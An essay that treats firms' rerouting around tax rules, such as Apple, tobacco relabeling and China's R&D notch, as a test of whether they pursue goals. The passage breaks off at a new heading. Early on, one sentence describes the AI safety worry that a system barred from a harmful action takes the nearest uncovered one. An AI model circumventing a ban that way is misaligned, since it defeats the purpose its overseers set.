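# Regulatory arbitrage and tax avoidance as a test of whether firms pursue goals

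## What it means to test a firm's goal by changing the rules

When a government closes off a profitable practice, the firms that relied on it often find another way to get much the same result. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, gives the example of Apple, which had put billions of dollars of profit in subsidiaries that exploited differences between US and Irish tax law. After Irish officials cracked down on the structure, Apple moved its strategy to Jersey, in the Channel Islands.

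Lawyers and economists study rerouting of this kind mostly because it costs governments money or defeats the purpose of a rule. It also bears on the older question of how an observer can tell that something pursues a goal. If a rule change blocks a firm's route to a result and the firm gets back to it by another route, that is evidence that the firm was pursuing the result and did not merely happen to follow the old practice. Blocking or altering a system's usual route to see whether it finds another is a perturbation test. People have run such tests on frogs and mice, and AI safety researchers worry about a related pattern, in which an AI system that is barred from one harmful action takes the most similar action that the ban does not cover.

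### Avoidance, arbitrage and relabeling

Tax avoidance means lowering tax by legal or arguably legal means, while tax evasion uses illegal ones, such as hiding income from the authorities. People who design a new arrangement often cannot know which side of the line it falls on, and the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for the unclear cases. Frank Partnoy, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to calling such planning "perfectly legal". Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that a new type of transaction usually comes before any ruling on it, so the parties are betting on how a court or an agency will treat it later.

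Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays much the same. The lighter rule may be in another country or apply to a different category of business in the same country. Shortly before the European Union's strict data protection law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Those users kept the same service, under looser privacy law. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought an ordinary broadcast station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties for the music it played. Pollman draws both examples from the technology industry, where there are many.

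Pandora's purchase comes close to relabeling, which means changing how something is classified or reported without changing the thing itself. The company did buy a station, but the purchase mattered because it changed Pandora's legal category. A real response is a change in what a firm makes, invests, sells or employs, and where. It would have been a real response if Pandora had played less music to owe less, or if Facebook had collected less data about the users in question. Many cases mix the two. A company that moves its profit to an island may need new subsidiaries, new contracts and perhaps a few local staff, while its factories and shops carry on as before.

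### Why ordinary behavior cannot show a goal

A firm that pays little tax may be trying to do so. Or it may have started in a low-tax country and never left, copied its competitors' structure, or kept an arrangement that an accountant set up decades ago for some other reason. While the rules stay the same, all of these firms can file similar tax returns, so another ten years of similar returns would not help anyone tell them apart.

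In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line, so their movements alone don't distinguish them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it and never go around the edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way around. Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path to reach it, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet "depends on accidents".

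The test depends on some route to the goal staying open, as James's second comparison, between air bubbles and a frog, illustrates. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar and stay there. A frog under the same jar first swims straight up, then explores, and finally swims down and out under the rim. If someone sealed the jar, the frog would end up as stuck as the bubbles, and its final position would not show what it was after, though its searching still might. Similarly, if a rule closes every route to a result at once, a firm's failure to get around it does not show that the firm lacked the goal.

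### Persistence, plasticity and basins

In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to state this kind of criterion without referring to minds. R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of goal-directed behavior is plasticity, meaning that the system reaches the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel's account also included persistence, which means that when something pushes the system off course, its behavior changes in a way that puts it back on course. Apple's move shows a little of both, since the shelter outlasted the Irish crackdown and two different structures served the same purpose.

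Writers in this tradition count a system as directed at a goal even if it oscillates around the goal or approaches it without reaching it. This standard suits firms, which seldom recover everything a new rule costs them. It is also the reason to measure a recovery share, the part of a rule's expected cost that the firm avoids by adapting.

Alex Flint gives a more recent version in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with another number halfway through, the program still converges on the square root of two. By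 contrast, billiard balls nudged while rolling come to rest somewhere else, with no tendency to move toward where they would otherwise have stopped.

James distinguished iron filings, which a card can stop from reaching a magnet, from lovers, who find a way around a wall. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, because it gets there from any starting point on the slopes, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand a wider range of disturbances than the ball alone. Any system will stop heading for its target if it is pushed far enough.

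For a firm, then, a sensible question is which disturbances it can absorb and how large they can be. A company may keep its taxes low when the tax rate changes but fail to do so when the legal definition of a subsidiary changes. Flint's definition also has the drawback of covering a ball rolling downhill. Anyone who says that a firm pursues low taxes presumably means more than that its taxes tend to fall, as a ball tends to roll downhill.

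### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, offers a criterion that excludes the ball. An agent, roughly, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the available information, so it covers what the system would do in situations that have not come up yet.

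Kenton and colleagues contrast a rock with a firm. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and the firm sets its price to maximize profit. Both the rock and the price are ideal for some outcome. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays as it was and the water runs past. If the firm's customers become more sensitive to price and the firm finds out, it will probably choose a different price. Kenton and colleagues use the example to argue against an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if an objective gives a compact description of its behavior. That measure depends only on what the system actually does, so it can wrongly count the rock as an agent.

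Their small worked example lets one check the idea with numbers. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Stepping right therefore wins the cheese with probability

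0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and stepping left wins it with probability 0.30. A mouse that is after the cheese steps right. So does a mouse that turns right out of habit.

Suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse lands on the wrong side 75 percent of the time. The cheese has not moved, but the odds have swapped, so stepping right now gets it 30 percent of the time and stepping left gets it 70 percent. Once it has learned about the ice, a mouse that is after the cheese steps left, while a mouse acting from habit keeps stepping right and usually misses the cheese.

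The same framework separates what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to cheese, so if its position no longer affected whether it ate, it should stop adjusting to the ice. A firm's low foreign tax bill can also be a means. If the home government began to collect, dollar for dollar, whatever tax the firm saved abroad, a firm that cares about its total tax would have no further reason to book profit in low-tax countries. If it continued anyway, it would be doing so either out of habit or for some other benefit.

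If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, so by this criterion the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Their proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. No real firm does, so a firm's failure to adapt is weaker evidence that it is not an agent than a rock's failure to adapt.

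### From the mouse to the firm

A firm's policy is how it arranges its affairs given the law, such as where it books profit, which subsidiary lends to which, and what it calls its products. A new rule changes the policy's effect, so that an arrangement that used to lower the firm's costs no longer does. The firm adapts if it changes the arrangement for that reason.

A hypothetical company earns $100 million before interest in a country with a 25 percent tax rate. It pays $40 million of interest a year on a loan from its subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent rate. The interest is deductible at home, so the group pays 25 percent of $60 million ($15 million) plus 5 percent of $40 million ($2 million), for a total of $17 million. Without the loan it would pay $25 million.

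Now the home government stops letting firms deduct interest paid to their own subsidiaries. If the company does nothing, like the rock, it pays $25 million at home and still owes $2 million abroad, for a total of $27 million. If it cancels the loan, its bill drops to $25 million. If it also sells its brand name to the subsidiary and pays $40 million a year in deductible royalties to use it, the bill goes back to $17 million.

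Canceling the loan and selling the brand both count as adapting under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because in each case the firm changes its policy when the policy's consequences change. Canceling the loan shows that a firm notices tax costs and drops an arrangement that has started to lose money. But a firm that sells the brand has found a new means to the old result, as Romeo did, and only this response is persistence in Nagel's sense.

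A firm's response to a rule change, or its lack of one, is weak evidence about its goals unless two conditions hold. First, the firm has to know about the change in time to act on it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that agents learn of before they settle on a policy from changes that arrive afterward. A retroactive tax on last year's profits is of the second kind, and even a firm determined to avoid tax would simply pay it. Second, any recovery has to come from the firm's own adjustment. If the tax bill returns to $17 million because profits collapsed, the firm has not adapted.

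### What a pass does and does not establish

A firm that passes the test has shown that it pursues the same result when the means change. That result need not be a fixed level. Flint remarks that a person working to make money has no final bank balance to reach and just keeps trying to make more, and the same is true of a company that would always rather pay less tax. A return to the old tax bill is a convenient benchmark for such a company, but there is no reason to think the old level was its target.

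Whether the firm has anything like a mind is a separate question, though James thought the test bore on it. He took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the criterion of mentality, and used it to mark out the subject matter of psychology. But the evidence he reports makes that hard to accept without reservations. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often wipe with the left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the movement had a purpose behind it, but James declined to say whether they had done justice to the case. A reader today is more likely to conclude that a system can switch means without being aware of anything, and a firm's legal department is not obviously better evidence of consciousness than the frog's spinal cord.

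Levin and Resnik (2026) argue in *Mind Everywhere* that goal-directedness should be tested empirically, whatever a system is made of. On that approach, a firm can be tested for goals just as a frog can. Showing that someone intended a result, meaning that they had it in mind and chose the means to achieve it, requires other evidence, such as memos and testimony. Flint sets the question of intention aside, observing that a tree regrows after someone cuts it at the trunk, though it has no central mind that could hold an intention.

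Rerouting also can't show who inside the firm holds the goal. Partnoy notes that the people who structure these transactions may not want what the firm wants. Some find a tax deal distasteful and refuse to work on it. Others get a share of the profit from each clever structure, so they build more of them than is good for the company. From outside, a firm that reroutes to serve its shareholders looks the same as one that reroutes to serve a team's bonuses. The opposite mistake, which biologists run into, is to credit a part with a goal that only the whole can have. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* treats this as a form of the metonymic fallacy, the confusion of a part with the thing it belongs to. Like the thermostat without its designers, a company's tax department may be a poor candidate for having a goal of its own.

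### Why the incentive to reroute lasts

Unlike most easy profits in finance, the reward for rerouting does not disappear as more firms go after it. In ordinary arbitrage, if the same good sells for one dollar in one place and two dollars in another, traders buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one until the prices meet. Economists call this outcome the law of one price. If regulatory arbitrage worked this way, the test would be much harder to interpret, because a firm that was slow to reroute might just have found the opportunity gone.

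Partnoy argues that trading does not close a price gap created by regulation. Suppose a bank owns a share worth $100 and a rule on bank capital adds a cost of 1 percent, so that holding the share costs $101 in all. A derivative, a contract whose value follows the share's, gives the bank the same economic position with an added cost of only 0.5 percent, or $100.50 in all. However much banks trade, the 50-cent gap remains, because it comes from the rule, which only a political process can change. Under what Partnoy calls the law of two prices, the gap lasts as long as the difference in regulation does, provided that some people go on making the regulated trade.

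That proviso matters because if everyone moved to the derivative, there would be one price again and no regulated trades left. Partnoy argues that many people keep using the costlier form because they differ in their moral views and in how likely they think a penalty is, and because markets are divided and information is uneven. This is plausible, but he argues from general considerations and does not measure how many stay or for how long. The gap is also smaller in practice than the rule alone would suggest, because the complicated version of a transaction usually costs more to set up. A bank has no reason to switch if it would spend 60 cents a share to save 50.

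A firm's delay is informative for the test because rivals do not use up the gain. The 50 cents is on offer in the fifth year after the rule as well as the first. If a firm still has not switched by then, it may have judged the switch too expensive, its staff may have balked, or it may not have been looking. The regulator, however, can remove the gain by putting the higher charge on the derivative as well. Partnoy expects such responses to come piecemeal, if at all, and each one puts a new obstacle in front of the same firm.

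## Choosing a rule change and measuring how far firms recover

Few rule changes make good tests of whether a firm pursues a goal. A usable one blocks the firm's current way of getting a result but leaves another way open. A ban that blocks every way is not a useful test, because the firm would fail whether or not it was pursuing the result.

The firms should not control when the rule changes. If an industry can delay a rule until its lawyers have a replacement for the old practice ready, the recovery will look faster than it was, because the lawyers did most of the work before the measurement began. A milder version of this problem is hard to avoid, since legislators often act against a practice because it has been growing, and so the firms' own behavior affects the timing.

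Records of the firms' costs and sales have to go back some years before the rule. It also helps a great deal if the rule exempts some similar firms. If a recession or a fall in prices changed the exempt firms' costs over the same years, it probably changed the affected firms' costs too, and an analyst can subtract that change. This condition fails more often than the others because a tax law tends to cover a whole industry at once.

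### The recovery share

Let C0 be what the firm paid before the rule. C1 is what it would have paid afterward had it carried on unchanged, and C2 is what it does pay, including the cost of rerouting, such as legal fees or a product that customers like less. Then

recovery share = (C1 − C2) / (C1 − C0).

The fraction is the extra cost the firm avoided divided by the extra cost the rule would have imposed if the firm had done nothing.

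For the hypothetical company that could no longer deduct interest paid to its foreign subsidiary, C0 is $17 million and C1 is $27 million. If it cancels the loan and pays $25 million, its recovery share is 2/10, or 20 percent. If it sells its brand name to the subsidiary and returns to $17 million, the share is 100 percent. If the brand arrangement also costs $1 million a year to run, C2 is $18 million and the share is 90 percent.

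The share can be negative if a firm pays for a new structure that a court then strikes down. It can also exceed 1 if the firm, in looking for a new route, finds one that is cheaper than the old one.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

C0 and C2 come from records, but analysts have to estimate C1 because the firm did not carry on unchanged. The formula can also be written as 1 − (C2 − C0) / (C1 − C0), which shows that overestimating C1 makes firms look better at escaping the rule than they are. Suppose the company ends up paying $22 million. With the correct C1 of $27 million, it recovered half. An analyst who put C1 at $37 million would get 75 percent, and one who put it at $23 million would get 17 percent.

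General trends usually affect the measurement through C1. Suppose the government bans the deduction and cuts the tax rate from 25 to 20 percent in the same year, and the company does nothing. It now pays $20 million at home and $2 million abroad. An analyst who still uses $27 million for C1 would credit the company with a 50 percent recovery. Comparing it with companies that have no such loans would reveal the mistake, because their bills would have fallen by a fifth in the same year.

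Anticipation mostly distorts the baseline, C0. If the company hears of the ban early, it might pay two years' interest, $80 million, in the last year before the ban starts, which cuts its tax bill that year to $9 million. Measured against that baseline, a company whose bill later fell all the way back to $17 million would seem to have recovered only 56 percent. Or the company might sell the brand name before the ban begins. Its bill would then be about the same in the years before and after, and the rule would appear to have had no effect. Taking the baseline from before the first public announcement fixes both problems.

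Recovery time is the time from the rule's announcement or start until the recovery share levels off. The choice of starting point matters when the two are far apart, since a firm can begin work as soon as it knows what is coming. "Levels off" also needs a stated tolerance, because shares keep drifting by a percentage point or two for years.

### Six questions for every case

1. What did the rule block?
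2. What result was the firm after?
3. What route replaced the old one?
4. How fast did the firm recover? (the recovery time)
5. How fully? (the recovery share)
6. At what cost, to the firm and to others?

The second question, what result the firm wanted, is the easiest to get wrong, because every firm passes the test if the analyst answers it only after seeing what the firm did. The result has to be specific enough that the firm could have failed to reach it.

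### The 2009 US tobacco tax

Congress raised the federal taxes on all tobacco products in a law on children's health insurance, which the president signed on February 4, 2009. The new rates took effect on April 1. The official rates are in *Federal Excise Tax Increase and Related Provisions*, from the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), the part of the Treasury that collects these taxes. Before the change, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco, the loose kind smokers use to make their own cigarettes, were both taxed at $1.0969 a pound. Afterward, the tax was $24.78 a pound on roll-your-own and $2.8311 on pipe tobacco.

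So if a maker takes a pound of roll-your-own and sells it as pipe tobacco, its recovery share is

(24.78 − 2.83) / (24.78 − 1.10) = 0.93.

*Fiscal and Policy Implications of Selling Pipe Tobacco for Roll-Your-Own Cigarettes* (Morris and Tynan, 2012) gives the old rate as $1.01, which would make the recovery 92 percent. Neither figure includes the cost of rerouting, which nobody seems to have measured. Each dollar per pound of that cost would lower the recovery by about four percentage points.

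Makers could switch from roll-your-own to pipe tobacco because US tax law defines both products by their appearance, type, packaging and labeling and does not mention any physical difference between them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, asked 15 makers of pipe tobacco what they had done, and three agreed to talk. According to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), all three had made the switch to stay competitive. One had changed the cut of its tobacco and put a new label on it, and its representative admitted there was no real difference. Another maker printed three-letter codes on its pipe tobacco, such as MRD for Marlboro Red and CML for Camel Light. Pipe smokers have no use for these codes, so they are good evidence that the maker was targeting cigarette smokers.

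In June 2009 the Treasury required the words "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appeared on a package, but the shift continued. The Treasury then asked for comments on defining pipe tobacco by its cut or moisture. Some commenters pointed out that a smoker could put a wide cut through a coffee grinder and let moist tobacco dry out.

Monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds in January 2009 to over 3 million in September 2011, while monthly sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000. An expert told GAO that the change of labels seemed to happen "overnight". GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) reports that roll-your-own's share of the combined market fell from 78 percent in fiscal 2008 to 5 percent in fiscal 2024. The sales figures in the 2012 report imply a share of 86 percent for fiscal 2008. GAO does not explain the discrepancy, but it is small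 compared with the fall.

Nkosi, Odani and Agaku (2022), in *20-Year Trends in Tobacco Sales and Self-Reported Tobacco Use*, give yearly sales, which make it possible to follow the recovery over time. If the mix of labels had stayed as it was in 2008, loose tobacco would have paid an average of $21.81 a pound at the new rates. That is C1 for the market as a whole. The rest follows from each year's mix:

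| Year | Roll-your-own, share of loose tobacco | Average federal tax per pound | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 86% | $1.10 | n/a |
| 2010 | 21% | $7.44 | 69% |
| 2011 | 13% | $5.68 | 78% |
| 2012 | 10% | $5.12 | 81% |
| 2014 | 7% | $4.47 | 84% |
| 2018 | 6% | $4.07 | 86% |
| 2020 | 5% | $4.03 | 86% |

The market recovered most of what it could in the first full year and had little left to gain after about 2013. Recovery could not have passed 92 percent, because the tax on real pipe tobacco also rose.

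### Small cigars and the three-pound line

The same law raised the tax on small cigars from $1.83 to $50.33 per thousand. A cigar counts as small if a thousand of them weigh three pounds or less. The tax on large cigars is a percentage of the maker's or importer's sale price, up to a maximum, and the law raised that percentage from about 21 to 52.75. Many small cigars already weighed close to three pounds per thousand, so makers could turn them into large cigars by packing the tobacco a little tighter on the same machines. Some then changed "small cigars" on the package to "filtered cigars" or just "cigars". Economists call a threshold like this a notch, because a small change in weight causes a jump in tax.

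For cigars that sell at $50 per thousand, the tax as large cigars is $26.38, so the recovery share is (50.33 − 26.38) / (50.33 − 1.83), or 49 percent. The share is higher for cheaper cigars. At $95.42 the two taxes are equal and firms have no reason to switch, so makers of more expensive small cigars would be a natural comparison group, but GAO does not split small-cigar sales by price.

Sales of large cigars also rose in anticipation of the 2009 tax increase. Congress normally charges a tobacco tax increase on stock that sellers already hold, so that nobody gains by hoarding, but the 2009 law exempted large cigars from this charge. Sales in the months just before April were therefore inflated, and using them as the baseline would make it too high.

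The baseline for pipe tobacco may have a similar problem. Morris and Tynan use 432,000 pounds a month, the average for the year before the tax. GAO's total for fiscal 2008 averages about 267,000 pounds a month, and sales were still below that in January 2009. Unless the two sources count differently, sales must have jumped in February and March, once makers knew the new rates. Morris and Tynan estimate that people had bought nearly 45 million pounds of pipe tobacco for rolling cigarettes by August 2011. The lower baseline would add about 5 million pounds to that estimate.

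### What the switch cost the government

Estimates of lost revenue depend heavily on the assumptions behind C1. Morris and Tynan put the federal loss on loose tobacco at $985 million from April 2009 through August 2011. GAO's range for the same market, over a period one month longer, is $255 million to $492 million. Morris and Tynan assume that every extra pound of pipe tobacco would otherwise have been taxed at the full roll-your-own rate. GAO assumes that people would have bought 3 to 6 percent less for every 10 percent increase in price, which is closer to what C1 is supposed to mean. After the tax increase, sales of loose tobacco grew by 31 percent a year, about twice as fast as before, and much of that growth would not have happened if all of it had been taxed at $24.78 a pound.

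With cigars included, GAO estimated a revenue loss of $615 million to $1.1 billion through September 2011. Its estimate through February 2014 was $2.6 billion to $3.7 billion, as McGinnis reported in *Tobacco tax law cost U.S. billions in revenue*. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) gave $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion through September 2018. The last two ranges are almost the same, though the later one covers a period nearly twice as long, so GAO probably calculated them differently and they shouldn't be read as a running total.

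As of February 2026, according to GAO, Congress had not passed a law to close the gap between the tax rates on pipe and roll-your-own tobacco. GAO estimated that taxing pipe tobacco at the roll-your-own rate would raise an additional $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion over the five fiscal years through 2029.

### A market can recover while no firm adapts

Suppose a market has two firms, one selling 86 pounds of roll-your-own tobacco and the other 14 pounds of pipe tobacco. After the tax rises, most of the first firm's customers switch to the second, so the first sells 10 pounds and the second sells 90. The average tax is $5.03 a pound instead of the $21.71 it would have been without the switch, which gives a recovery share of 81 percent. Yet neither firm has responded to the tax, and the first still pays $24.78 on every pound it sells.

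Both smokers and manufacturers switched. A shop with a rolling machine could turn pipe tobacco into a carton of 200 cigarettes in about eight minutes, and GAO's staff made one in Maryland for about $25, half the price of a discount carton nearby. Using pipe tobacco instead of roll-your-own saved the customer almost $9 a carton in federal tax. Nkosi and colleagues found that pipe tobacco sales rose sharply, while throughout the period less than 1 percent of adults reported smoking a pipe. Without a group of firms unaffected by the tax for comparison, this is the best evidence that the growth in sales did not come from a trend in pipe smoking.

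There is some evidence that makers adapted too. GAO found that the number of companies making only roll-your-own tobacco fell sharply after 2009, while the number making only pipe tobacco rose. It also found roll-your-own brands that had become pipe tobacco brands with nearly the same packaging. But company counts can also change through market selection, as some firms close and others open, and three interviews out of 15 are a small, self-selected sample.

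The cigar market shows the difficulty more clearly. When the tax took effect, domestic makers produced more than 93 percent of the large cigars sold in the United States, but by fiscal 2024 imports made up 76 percent. The firms selling cheap, low-taxed cigars by then were largely not the ones that had been selling them in 2009.

Averages can mislead in the same way. The average price at which makers and importers sold large cigars fell from $244 per thousand before the tax to $189 afterward. GAO takes the drop as a sign that firms were avoiding the tax, for instance by selling first to a friendly middleman at a low price and paying tax on that price. Treasury officials said such deals had become more common. But billions of cheap former small cigars had just moved into the large category, which would have lowered the average even if no one had changed a price.

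Makers had other reasons to prefer the pipe label. Later rules banned candy flavors and words like "light" for roll-your-own but not for pipe tobacco, and barred the Postal Service from shipping roll-your-own. The tax probably started the shift, because sales moved in April 2009 and Congress did not pass the first of these rules until June. The tax's share of the shift in later years, such as 2015 or 2020, is harder to estimate.

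| Question | Loose tobacco | Small cigars |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Selling roll-your-own at a tax of $1.10 a pound | Selling light cigars at a tax of $1.83 per thousand |
| What result was sought? | Cheap tobacco for homemade cigarettes | Cheap cigars much like cigarettes |
| What replaced the old route? | A pipe tobacco label, sometimes with a wider cut | Slightly heavier cigars |
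| How fast? | Mostly by 2010, level from about 2013 | Small cigars down from half the market to 8% by fiscal 2010 |
| How fully? | 93% for a relabeled pound, 86% across the market by 2020 | 49% at a price of $50 per thousand, nothing at $95.42 |
| At what cost? | To makers, unknown but probably small; to the government, $255–492 million by September 2011 | To makers, a little more tobacco; to the government, $360–559 million by September 2011 |

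## Telling real changes from relabeling

Two firms can have the same recovery share even if one reclassified an expense and the other closed a factory and opened one abroad. The share measures only the cost they avoided, so an analyst who wants to know what the firms were pursuing also has to find out what they changed and what they gave up.

### Slemrod's hierarchy

The economist Joel Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, describes a "clear hierarchy" in how people and businesses respond to tax. They most readily change the timing of transactions, and then make financial and accounting changes, including what he calls "renaming", such as moving income into a category or country with a lower rate. They change real activity, such as work, saving and investment, much less.

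His main evidence comes from the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. The act cut the top rate on personal income from 50 to 28 percent and the basic corporate rate from 46 to 34 percent. But it raised the top rate on long-term capital gains, the profit from selling assets such as shares, from 20 to 28 percent starting in 1987. Owners owe this tax only when they sell, so many sold before the increase. *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s* (Slemrod 1996) reports that capital gains were 96.3 percent higher in 1986 than in 1985. The surge did not last. On a consistent definition of income, the top 0.5 percent of taxpayers did not have a larger share of all capital gains after 1986 than in 1982–85.

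The act also led to a lot of relabeling. It put the top personal rate below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began. An S corporation pays no corporate income tax, and its owners report its profit on their personal returns. Companies made about 375,000 filings for S status in the first half of 1987, compared with about 150,000 per half-year between 1983 and 1986. The combined net income of S corporations rose from $8.3 billion in 1986 to $32.3 billion in 1990, while the number of returns from ordinary corporations fell by more than 450,000. A plumbing company that becomes an S corporation does the same work as before, but its owner's income appears to rise in the personal tax statistics.

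The economist Martin Feldstein followed a group of taxpayers through the reform and found that taxable income rose by 71.6 percent among the 57 couples in the top brackets. Slemrod points out that one taxpayer accounted for almost half of the growth in the couples' income from partnerships and S corporations. That taxpayer's S corporation income went from about $5,000 in 1985 to over $3 million in 1988. The taxpayer may have built a very successful business in three years, or may have already owned a large ordinary corporation and converted it to an S corporation.

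The claim that real changes are the smallest is less secure than the rest. Wages and salaries made up 41.5 percent of the increase in income reported by the top 0.5 percent from 1984 to 1990. Slemrod could not determine how much of this came from longer hours, higher pay for the same work, or employers replacing untaxed benefits with taxable pay. Most of this evidence is also about rich households. For firms, he found that large US manufacturers with a subsidiary in a tax haven tended to pay less US tax relative to their sales or assets. This is consistent with income shifting but does not show whether it is larger than real changes.

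### Why relabeling can leave real activity alone

A firm that goes on making and selling exactly what it did before a tax rise may still care about tax, because it may have responded by putting more effort into avoidance. *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* (Slemrod, 1998) models a person who chooses both how much to work and how much effort to put into avoidance, but the model also applies to a firm choosing how much to produce.

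Let Y be true income, A the amount kept out of the tax base, t the tax rate and C the cost of avoidance, which includes advisers' fees and the risk of a penalty. The taxpayer keeps

Y − t(Y − A) − C.

An extra dollar of true income normally adds t to the tax bill. But if a given amount of avoidance costs less as true income rises, the extra dollar also lowers the cost of avoidance, C. Slemrod calls this the avoidance-facilitating effect, and the effective tax on the extra dollar is t minus the reduction in C.

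Suppose a company earns $100 million, faces a 25 percent rate and reports $60 million. How much tax discourages it from earning another million depends on what determines C:

- If C depends only on the amount avoided, higher earnings do not make avoidance any cheaper. The company pays 25 percent on the extra million.
- If C depends on the share of income avoided, the company can avoid tax on part of the extra million at a modest cost. With C = 0.3125 × A²/Y, avoiding $40 million is the best choice and costs $5 million. At $101 million of income, tax and avoidance costs together rise by $200,000, so the effective rate on the extra million is 20 percent.
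- If C depends only on reported income, the company can earn $101 million, still report $60 million and pay nothing more. The effective rate is zero.

In Slemrod's extreme case, tax has no compensated effect on work, meaning that it does not change the reward for working a little more, though it may still leave the person poorer. A firm in this position could care a great deal about tax and still leave its production unchanged when the rate changes. So unchanged production is evidence that a firm lacks a tax goal only if its reporting has also stayed the same.

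A government's policies also affect how firms respond to its taxes. Slemrod and Yitzhaki's *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (2002) argues that the size of the avoidance response depends partly on policy, because enforcement changes the cost of avoidance. Kopczuk's *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income* (2003) found that in the United States, how strongly reported income responds to tax rates depends on which deductions are available. In a perturbation test, the same firm might therefore relabel under a lax tax authority and move its operations under a strict one.

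### Four checks

Researchers can check for relabeling by comparing what a firm reports with something it cannot easily rename, such as the number of its employees or the tons it ships. Sales of pipe tobacco rose sharply after 2009 while hardly anyone reported smoking a pipe, so the growth looked like relabeling.

If firms did not care about a threshold, their numbers would vary smoothly across it, so bunching on the favorable side of a notch shows that some firms were aiming for it. Bunching does not show whether they relabeled something or made a real change, because a firm can reach a threshold either way. A car maker, for example, can add weight to a car.

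Analysts can check whether the change reverses after the deadline. When owners sell early to beat a tax increase, fewer sales follow in later years, as happened with capital gains after 1986. An analyst who stopped collecting data at the end of 1986 would have mistaken the change in timing for a boom in selling.

Finally, researchers can look for the effects a real change would have. Real research should eventually make a firm more productive, while travel expenses filed under research should not. This check takes years of data, and selection can bias it, because firms that do more research may have been more productive to begin with.

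### Research spending in China

China's InnoCom program taxes the profits of qualifying high-tech companies at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, companies have to spend a minimum share of their sales on research and development (R&D), and the minimum depends on their size. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They counted the firms at each level of R&D spending and fitted a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold to estimate how many firms would have been near it without the tax cut.

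| Annual sales (yuan) | R&D required, share of sales | Rise in reported R&D intensity near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

Firms of each size bunched at their own threshold and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms provide something close to a perturbation test. Before 2008, they had preferential rates of 15 to 24 percent and little reason to join the program, and they did not bunch at the 5 percent threshold that then applied. A 2008 reform abolished these rates, and afterward they bunched at 3 percent. A firm that had lost a 15 percent rate could regain it by joining the program, though it had to bear the cost of qualifying.

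The last column of the table is evidence of relabeling. Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel. At the threshold, the other administrative expenses fall abruptly as a share of sales, as they would if firms had moved some of them into the R&D line. The drop equals roughly a quarter to a third of the R&D a firm needs to qualify. Firms show no such drop at the thresholds that apply to other size groups, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms misreported their sales.

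The drop alone is not enough to measure how much relabeling the program caused, because the firms that join differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore modeled the choice between real and relabeled research, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabeled. They also estimated that doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by 9 percent, so at least some of the research had the effect that research should have. The remaining three-quarters of reported R&D is not all new research, since firms would have done some of it without the tax cut. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may really have shifted money from administration to research, or begun to count research they had previously overlooked.

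In their model, real research makes relabeling safer, because a firm with a genuine laboratory is less likely to be penalized for padding its research budget. Here the avoidance-facilitating effect gives firms a reason to do more real research.

The relabeled part is good evidence of a tax goal, because filing a travel bill under research does little for a firm except lower its tax. The firm gets around the obstacle while giving up little, so relabeling shows almost nothing about how much it would sacrifice to pay less tax.

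### The British cap on debt

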